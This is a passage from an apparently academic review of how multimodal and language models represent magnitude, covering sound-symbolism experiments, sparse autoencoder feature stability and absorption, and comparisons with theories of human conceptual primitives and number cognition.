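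Language can also create correspondences. *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (2026) describes the brightness–weight illusion, in which people assume that bright objects weigh less, perhaps because "light" can mean both bright and not heavy. A language model could learn this inverse association from the word alone, just as photographs of clouds activated a latent for cloud computing in LLaVA.

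### Early tests with spelling and pictures

The first tests of magnitude symbolism in multimodal models used pictures and written names, without sound. Loakman and colleagues generated pictures of tiny and huge versions of 25 kinds of thing, such as chairs and insects. They asked models to choose between two names for each picture, such as "Zil" and "Zal", and compared the choices with the majority vote of ten people. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 58.5 per cent of the time, Gemini Pro 52.2 per cent, and the three sizes of LLaVA between 50 and 56 per cent. Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

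When the prompt explained that magnitude symbolism links a word's sound to size, GPT-4's score rose to 76.5 per cent and Gemini Pro's to 61.8. Loakman and colleagues infer that the models understood the relationship but had been focusing on other aspects of the pictures. The hint may instead have helped GPT-4 recall a rule about vowels from its training text, which it could apply to the spelling without otherwise connecting sound and size.

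Results for shape depended on the method. According to Verhoef and colleagues, an earlier study by Alper and Averbuch-Elor found strong evidence of the bouba–kiki effect in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. Verhoef and colleagues found no conclusive evidence when they tested CLIP, GPT-4o and two other models by measuring how probable each made-up word was for a given picture.

### Attention to "big" and "small"

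*Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 8,052 real words whose sound suggests their meaning, such as "boom", and 2,930 made-up words. The models received each word in ordinary spelling, in phonetic symbols or as synthetic speech, and chose which of two opposites, such as "big" and "small" or "fast" and "slow", fit it better. The reference answers for the made-up words came from human ratings of how different types of speech sound relate to each pair of opposites.

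Scores for made-up words, averaged over models and forms of input, beat the guessing baseline on 68 per cent of the pairs of opposites. For "big" and "small" and for "fast" and "slow", the models did better with made-up words when given audio instead of spelling. This suggests that they used some acoustic information, and it is the most direct behavioural evidence here that sound affects judgments of size.

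Jeong and colleagues then examined attention inside Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For each speech sound in a word, they measured how strongly attention linked it to each of the two options:

share for "big" = attention to "big" / (attention to "big" + attention to "small").

They averaged over both orders of the options because position affects attention. A share of 0.5 means no preference. The vowel in "mal" had a higher share for "big" and the vowel in "meal" for "small", which matches the associations people make. The table gives the average share for the correct option across all pairs of opposites.

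| Words | Phonetic symbols | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up | 0.523 | 0.506 |
| Real | 0.507 | 0.501 |

A share of 0.506 means that the correct option received only about 2 per cent more attention than the wrong one. Even this small preference may not come from the sounds, because Jeong and colleagues included only the questions that the model answered correctly. A model that guessed, but always gave slightly more attention to the option it was about to choose, would also average above 0.5 on these questions, because the option it chose was always the correct one. Measuring the shares for wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Attention should still favour the option that fits the sounds if sound symbolism is the cause, and the chosen option if attention merely follows the choice.

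Attention also has no simple relation to feature directions, because it determines how much information one position takes from another, but not what that information is or which direction the model writes it along. Attention could strongly link a speech sound to the word "big" even if the model represented loudness, vowel quality and size along unrelated directions.

### Matching sounds to shapes

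In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of human speech and compared models with people on the same material. They studied roundness, which is not a magnitude, but theirs is the most careful test of whether models connect sounds with pictures. Four omni models heard "bouba" or "kiki" and chose between a rounded shape and a pointed one. The table shows how often each model made the expected choice, averaged over prompts in ten languages.

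| | "Bouba" with rounded (%) | "Kiki" with pointed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 62 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 51 | 50 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 67 | 64 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 18 | 77 |
| Gemini3.5-Flash | 100 | 100 |

The three open models' choices of shape mostly had nothing to do with the sound. Gemma always chose the shape that came first in the prompt, and MiniCPM did so 70 per cent of the time. Qwen3-Omni chose the pointed shape 80 per cent of the time. If the researchers had tested only "kiki", Qwen3-Omni would have appeared to outperform people.

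Gemini may have earned its perfect score without hearing the sounds as people do. Tsai and colleagues also had the models rate how rounded and how pointed 536 less familiar made-up words sounded. Gemini's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.39, compared with 0.47 for Qwen3-Omni and a maximum of 0.84 given how consistent the human ratings were. The researchers suggest that Gemini recognized "bouba" and "kiki", which appear in many discussions of the effect. Repeating the matching task with some of the less familiar words would test this.

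The weakness seems to lie in how the models process sound. All four models' ratings of pictured shapes correlated closely with people's (0.94 to 0.97). People's judgments of speech depended most on spectral tilt, the balance of energy between low and high frequencies, but none of the models relied on it to a similar extent. Tsai and colleagues also converted the vectors at each layer of Qwen3-Omni into predicted ratings. In the late layers, the predictions for rounded and pointed shapes separated clearly for pictures but hardly at all for sounds. This method can miss a roundness direction that the model has not yet translated into a rating, but the results show no sign of one shared by pictures and sounds.

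### From matching to a common direction

If an omni model reliably matched a loud chord with an elephant and a soft chord with a mouse, it might have a common direction for "more", or it might have learned only that large things tend to be loud. The format of the task could also produce the match. Verhoef and colleagues note that when people see two pictures that differ in one respect and two names that differ in one respect, the contrast itself encourages them to match one difference to the other. A model could similarly identify the greater item in each pair and match those, which requires only recognizing that one item exceeds the other, as in the experiments with infants. Presenting a single chord and asking for a size would remove this cue.

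An intervention could then distinguish a learned association from a common direction. The experimenter would take a loudness direction from recordings, add it to the model's vectors for a picture of a dog, and ask the model how big the dog is. Both a learned association and a common direction could raise that estimate. But if the model has a general direction for "more", adding the loudness direction should also raise its estimates of how many dogs are in the picture and how long a walk will take, even though loudness is a poor guide to either. A learned association between loudness and size should affect only the size estimate. None of the studies of sound symbolism described here includes such an intervention.

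## Comparing learned features with proposed human primitives

Suppose adding a loudness direction to a model's vectors also raised its estimates of size, number and duration. The model would then have something like a general feature for "more". Several theories of the human mind treat concepts of this kind as primitives, meaning that people don't build them from simpler concepts. The feature would support those theories only if several further premises were true, and research on sparse autoencoders gives reasons to doubt most of them.

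### Three proposals

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard propose about 65 semantic primes, word meanings that nobody can define in simpler terms. Their list includes BIG, SMALL, MUCH/MANY, MORE and VERY. As evidence, they say that attempts to define a prime go in circles, as when a dictionary explains "big" as "of considerable size", and that every language has a word, phrase or affix for each prime. Critics reply that failing to find a definition doesn't prove there is none, and that whether a language has a given prime depends on how the analyst treats words with several meanings. The best-known dispute is about Pirahã, an Amazonian language that, according to the linguist Daniel Everett, has no number words or quantifiers.

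The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey propose that babies are born with a few specialized systems, called core knowledge, which they share with other animals. Two deal with number. One represents large numbers approximately, and the other keeps track of up to three or four individual objects. The main evidence is that the same limits appear at different ages and in different species, such as the ratio limit that Xu and Spelke found in six-month-olds. Carey argues that children construct exact whole numbers later, by learning to count, so even on this theory "twelve" is not a primitive. Critics point out that babies might be responding to area or density rather than number, and that six-month-olds have already had time to learn from experience.

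The philosopher Mark Johnson and the linguist George Lakoff propose image schemas, simple patterns that people acquire from bodily experience, such as containers, paths, scales and vertical position. They argue that people understand abstract ideas by extending these patterns. On this account, we say that prices "rise" because we have often seen a pile or a water level get higher as the amount increases. In music, the vertical pattern would explain why we call notes "high" or "low", and the path pattern why we describe a melody as leaving home and returning. Most of the evidence comes from language, and critics object that the argument is circular because it uses the expressions as evidence for the pattern and then uses the pattern to explain the expressions. Persian speakers call high notes thin and low notes thick, so height is not the only way to think about pitch.

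### The argument from a shared feature

To conclude that a feature shared by text, music and images corresponds to a human primitive, we would have to accept at least five claims:

1. The feature belongs to the model and is not a product of the method that found it.
2. It has no simpler parts.
3. Its label is correct.
4. The model did not copy it from human language.
5. The theory about people makes a prediction that the feature could have failed to match.

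### Does the feature belong to the model?

If an SAE finds the features a model really has, retraining it from a different random start should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 per cent. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents than smaller ones.

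The threshold is also fairly low. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two directions can count as shared with only about half of their variance in common.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. About 52 per cent of latents had a counterpart in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent. The latents look more reproducible than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used a different model and different SAEs, and required only decoder vectors to match.

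Stable latents were more common on average, active on 0.44 per cent of tokens compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones. Deleting stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The link between frequency and stability is encouraging for magnitude, because words for size and amount are common. But frequency doesn't guarantee stability. Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of latents that appeared in only one SAE but were active more often than latents that appeared in all of them.

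A feature can also be unstable because it is one of several that share a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also spanned much the same subspace from one SAE to the next.

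This could easily happen with magnitude. Heinzerling and Inui found that a property such as population took up two or three dimensions in Llama-2-13B. If different SAEs split such a subspace into different directions, a researcher comparing single latents would find no stable feature for population, even though the model represents it in the same subspace. Comparing whole subspaces would avoid this mistake.

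Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about single features. They measured the average cosine between the best-matched latents of two SAEs and reached about 0.80 with Top-K SAEs on language-model vectors. The share of latents that match can differ from this average. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the threshold of 0.7.

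They also rely on a theorem that two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if both reconstruct enough suitable examples perfectly with at most k active features out of d. The number of examples in the theorem is

n = k × (number of ways to choose k features from d)².

In the simulation, with 16 features and 3 active at a time, n is about 940,000. That many examples may not be necessary, since a Top-K SAE matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.97 using only 50,000. But with 16,384 latents and 64 active, as in the GPT-2 experiment, n has more than 360 digits, so no real dataset is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

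The studies also differ on which kind of SAE is more reliable. In Song and colleagues' simulation, Top-K did much better than an SAE with a penalty on total activation, which scored 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the penalty version more stable in real language models, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In GPT-2, fewer than 1 per cent of the penalty version's latents were unstable, but it reconstructed 83 to 86 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for Top-K.

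An SAE can reconstruct accurately without learning reproducible features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference. But in one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. More training helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

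### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds also depend on how many latents it has. In a blog post, Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2. The larger SAE had 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding these to the smaller SAE one at a time improved its reconstruction in 628 cases, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Many of the remaining latents were finer versions of ones the smaller SAE already had, which researchers call feature splitting. A small SAE might have no latent for "large", a medium one might have one, and a big one might have separate latents for large animals, large buildings and large sums of money.

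Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists but stays inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose "large" lies along (1, 0) and everything else typical of elephants lies along (0, 1), so an elephant has the embedding (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each direction reconstructs this embedding by activating both, for a total activation of 2. If the elephant latent instead points along (0.71, 0.71), that latent alone can reconstruct (1, 1) with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the representation is sparser, so training favours the second arrangement. The "large" latent is then active on whales and cathedrals but not on elephants.

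*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a general version of this for any pair of features in which the specific one implies the general one. As absorption increases, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty keeps falling. Absorption could distort comparisons between modalities. If an SAE absorbed "large" into its elephant latent for pictures but not for text, the "large" latent would respond to the phrase "a huge elephant" but not to a photograph of one, even if the model used the same size direction for both.

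### Can we divide it further?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on a first SAE's latent directions to test whether latents have parts. This "meta-SAE" expresses each latent's direction as a sum of a small number of more basic directions. It split a latent for Einstein into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

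Such compounds arise, like the "elephant picture" latent in the first worked example, because one active latent can replace two. With three colours and three shapes, training for sparsity can lead an SAE with room for nine latents to learn "blue square" instead of separate "blue" and "square" latents. A "huge building" latent could arise in the same way.

A meta-SAE would be a good tool for studying magnitude. If the latents for huge buildings, huge dogs and huge debts all contained one common component, that component would be a better candidate for a primitive than any of the three latents. But this wouldn't show that the component has no parts, because the researcher chooses how many components the meta-SAE can use. Any direction can also be written as a sum of others, for example (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5) plus (0.5, −0.5). Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an SAE to suit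 the task, and are unsure whether basic units exist.

A concept can have its own direction without being simple. For example, SAEs have latents for dolphins and skyscrapers, which nobody proposes as primitives of thought. A layer has room for far more directions than it has dimensions, so a model can have a direction for any concept that is useful for prediction, however complicated its definition.

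Some proposed primes, such as VERY and MORE, may not be directions at all, so a search for single directions could miss them even in a model that handles them well. Suppose "large" is at +2 on a size direction and "small" is at −2. Adding 1 to represent "very" correctly gives +3 for "very large", but it gives −1 for "very small", which would make "very small" larger than "small". Multiplying by 1.5 gives +3 and −3, so VERY behaves more like multiplication than like the addition of a fixed vector. MORE relates two amounts, so a model might compute it only when it has both to compare.

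### Is the label right?

Researchers usually label latents automatically, as Koriagin and colleagues did with Gemini, and score each label by how well it predicts whether the latent is active on new passages. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each latent and found an average score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A high score for a label doesn't show that the latent is a real unit of the model. The label for one latent, "definite articles and other words common in legal language", scored 0.91, although the latent's cosine with its best match in another SAE was only 0.27. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Stable latents mostly disappeared, but labels could still get high scores.

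These scores are also a poor test of whether a latent represents magnitude. One of Paulo and Belrose's most stable latents, described as "adverbs that express frequency", with "often" and "sometimes" as examples, scored 0.94 in one SAE and 0.99 in the other. Frequency is a kind of amount, but the test checks only whether the latent is active, so the score doesn't show whether the latent ranks "always" above "rarely".

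A latent may also fail to respond to much of the text its label describes, even when the label scores well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably latents respond to text that resembles their known examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation did not explain the failures, since people who compared a sample of the non-activating passages with the originals rated 79 per cent of them indistinguishable, against 83 per cent for genuine examples.

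Six per cent of well-labelled latents is a small share, but the test left out most latents in this SAE because they were rare or needed more context than a short passage provides. Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger. A latent labelled "large quantities" could therefore fail to activate on many large quantities, perhaps because of absorption.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another failure, in which a latent's description also fits unrelated latents. For example, "large things" might describe one latent for physical size, another for fame and a third for expensive purchases.

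A more basic problem for comparing latents with human concepts is that the labelling model writes in English. It will describe any latent using concepts English speakers already have, even if the latent tracks a property for which we have no word, so some resemblance to human concepts is guaranteed. The problem is worse for semantic primes. Wierzbicka and Goddard hold that primes can paraphrase any meaning, so if they are right, we could restate every label in primes whatever the latent does.

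### Did the model copy it from us?

A model trained on human writing can reproduce human judgments about things it has never experienced. Marjieh and colleagues mention an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that gave GPT models tasks from perception research. The models judged from text alone how similar pairs of stimuli were in six domains: pitch, loudness, colour, taste, musical timbre and consonants. Their judgments correlated with people's in all six, and reproduced the colour circle and the pitch spiral. GPT-4, which had also been trained on images, was not consistently better at colour.

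The models must have learned these answers from text in which people describe what they perceive, since they can't hear or taste anything themselves. If such a model had a human-like loudness scale, this would be good evidence that the scale can be recovered from human language, but poor evidence that a second kind of mind had arrived at it independently. Multimodal models have the same problem, because people write the captions in their training data.

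Because multimodal models learn from human language, their features are weaker evidence for some theories of primitives than for others. The problem is most serious for core knowledge, which is supposed to exist before language. For image schemas, a direction for "more" that partly pointed towards "up" could come from phrases such as "high prices" and "falling sales", and would add nothing to the evidence from language that critics already consider circular. The theory of semantic primes is about word meanings, so text is at least the right kind of data, but a match could mean only that people use "big" and "much" differently and the model has learned their usage.

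Models also learn patterns from text that are not part of any of these theories. For example, the language models that Marjieh and colleagues tested treated 100 and 200 as similar partly because the numerals differ by one digit.

One remedy is to study models trained without language. MAE, which learned from images alone, had a number direction that carried over only between dots and spheres, where it might represent covered area rather than number. A match with human number concepts would be impressive in such a model, but so far the match is weak. Humans still influence image-only training, because they decide what to photograph and how much of the frame it should fill. They influence music even more, since they compose and record it for human ears.

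### What each theory predicts

The table gives one reasonable reading of what each of the three theories implies about vectors, since none of them was written with vectors in mind.

| Proposal | What would match | What would not match |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic primes | Separate directions for size, amount and duration, alike in all languages | A single direction for all three, or different divisions in different languages |
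| Core knowledge | Approximate number whose precision depends on ratio, in pictures and sounds | Precision that depends on absolute difference |
| Image schemas | A direction for "more" that partly points towards "up" | A direction for "more" unrelated to vertical position |

The first row has separate directions because BIG, MUCH/MANY and A LONG TIME are separate items on Wierzbicka and Goddard's list. A single direction for every quantity would fit Walsh's Theory of Magnitude better. But MORE is also on the list, and it applies to any quantity. A defender of the primes could therefore cite separate directions as confirmation of BIG and MUCH/MANY, or a shared direction as confirmation of MORE. The prediction tests the primes only if the researcher commits to it before examining the model's features.

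Some made-up probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a model would have a direction for "large" with a probability of 0.9 if BIG is a human primitive, and 0.8 if it isn't, because the direction is useful for predicting text either way. Someone who began with even odds should then move only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

after finding it. With a riskier prediction, which would come true with a probability of 0.6 if the theory is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, the same person should move to 86 per cent. Most of the findings about magnitude in models are closer to the first case.

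### From cosine similarity to reaction time

The most specific comparison between models and people concerns number. This comparison depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a measurement of one system with a measurement of another. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) tests models for three patterns seen in how quickly people decide which of two numbers is larger. People are faster when the numbers are further apart (the distance effect). At a given distance, they are faster when the numbers are small, so they compare 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9 (the size effect). They are also faster when the ratio between the numbers is larger (the ratio effect). A mental number line with logarithmic spacing would explain all three effects.

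Language models have no comparable reaction times, so the paper assumes that the higher the cosine between two numbers' embeddings, the longer a person would take to tell them apart. It applies this assumption to the numbers 1 to 9 in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. For the distance effect, the researchers averaged the cosines of all pairs at each distance, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a straight line, which explained about 95 per cent of the variance. For the size effect, the figure was 84 per cent with digits but only 52 to 60 per cent with number words. For the ratio effect, they fitted a curve, which explained 79 per cent.

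Averaging and rescaling make these figures look more impressive than they are. Averaging removes the differences between pairs of numbers at the same distance and leaves only eight points for the line to fit. Rescaling hides the size of the effect, so a fall in cosine from 0.981 to 0.980 looks the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.2. When the researchers arranged the numbers along a single line to match the cosines, the numbers' positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with a logarithmic scale, and 2 and 9 were the furthest out of place.

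Cosine can also produce a size effect without any logarithmic spacing. Suppose a model represents the number n as (5, n), so that the numbers are evenly spaced along the second coordinate, and the first coordinate is the same for all of them. The cosine between 1 and 2 is then

(25 + 2) / (√26 × √29) ≈ 0.983,

and the cosine between 8 and 9 is

(25 + 72) / (√89 × √106) ≈ 0.999.

Under the linking hypothesis, 8 and 9 should be harder to tell apart than 1 and 2, as they are for people, although both pairs of embeddings are exactly 1 apart. If the constant is removed, so that n becomes (0, n), the cosine between any two numbers is 1 and all three effects disappear, even though the model has a perfect number direction. Using the distance between embeddings, as Cacioli did, avoids both problems.

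The human side of the link is uncertain too. In the simulations by Van Opstal and Verguts, the distance effect came from the connections that lead to the decision, so people's reaction times may not reveal how they represent numbers. In some models, the arrangement of numbers also fails to predict the model's own comparisons. Mistral-7B had a clear logarithmic arrangement but did no better than guessing when Cacioli asked it which of two numbers was larger. It is therefore risky to use such an arrangement to predict how people compare numbers.

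*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* acknowledges that each effect might need its own linking hypothesis and doesn't claim that the models process numbers as people do.

### Why convergence could still matter

Some resemblances still deserve attention. Models and people differ in their materials, learning methods and experience, so if both organize quantities in the same way, the reason is probably something they share, such as regularities in the world or the demands of the task. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis makes a similar argument about models trained on different kinds of data.

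The instability of SAEs weakens this argument less than it might seem to, because different models can organize their features similarly even when individual latents don't match. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired latents from different language models by how strongly their activations correlated, then compared how the paired directions were arranged relative to one another. In the middle layers, the arrangements were more alike than with random pairings. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of unrelated systems would provide, because many of the models came from the same family, such as two sizes of Gemma, and the researchers kept only pairs whose top examples had a word in common. Still, together with the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2, it suggests that much of the structure is in the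 models and not just in the SAEs.

Models can contribute most to arguments about learning. A common reason for calling a concept innate is that children couldn't have learned it from the evidence available to them. If a network with no built-in number system acquires a logarithmic number line from text, text contains enough information for at least one kind of learner to acquire it. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* makes this argument and concludes that there is less need to assume "pre-programmed neural circuitry" in people.

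But a concept can be both learnable and innate, since evolution might have built in something that a baby could also have learned from experience. Language models also read far more text than any child hears, whereas babies can tell 8 objects from 16 before they can read. A model trained on video and sound like what an infant sees and hears in its first months would be a much better test. Success would show that this experience is sufficient for a learner with that architecture, but failure would be harder to interpret because a different architecture might have succeeded. For example, Pang and colleagues' small model couldn't name the number of stones on a crowded Go board, but that doesn't show that people are born knowing how to count to 75.

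Psychologists still have to test newborns, as Bonn and colleagues did, to find out whether people are born with a sense of magnitude. Models can help them choose what to test. For example, if an image-only model learned a shared direction for number and area but a separate one for duration, experimenters could check whether newborns confuse number with area more often than they confuse either with duration.
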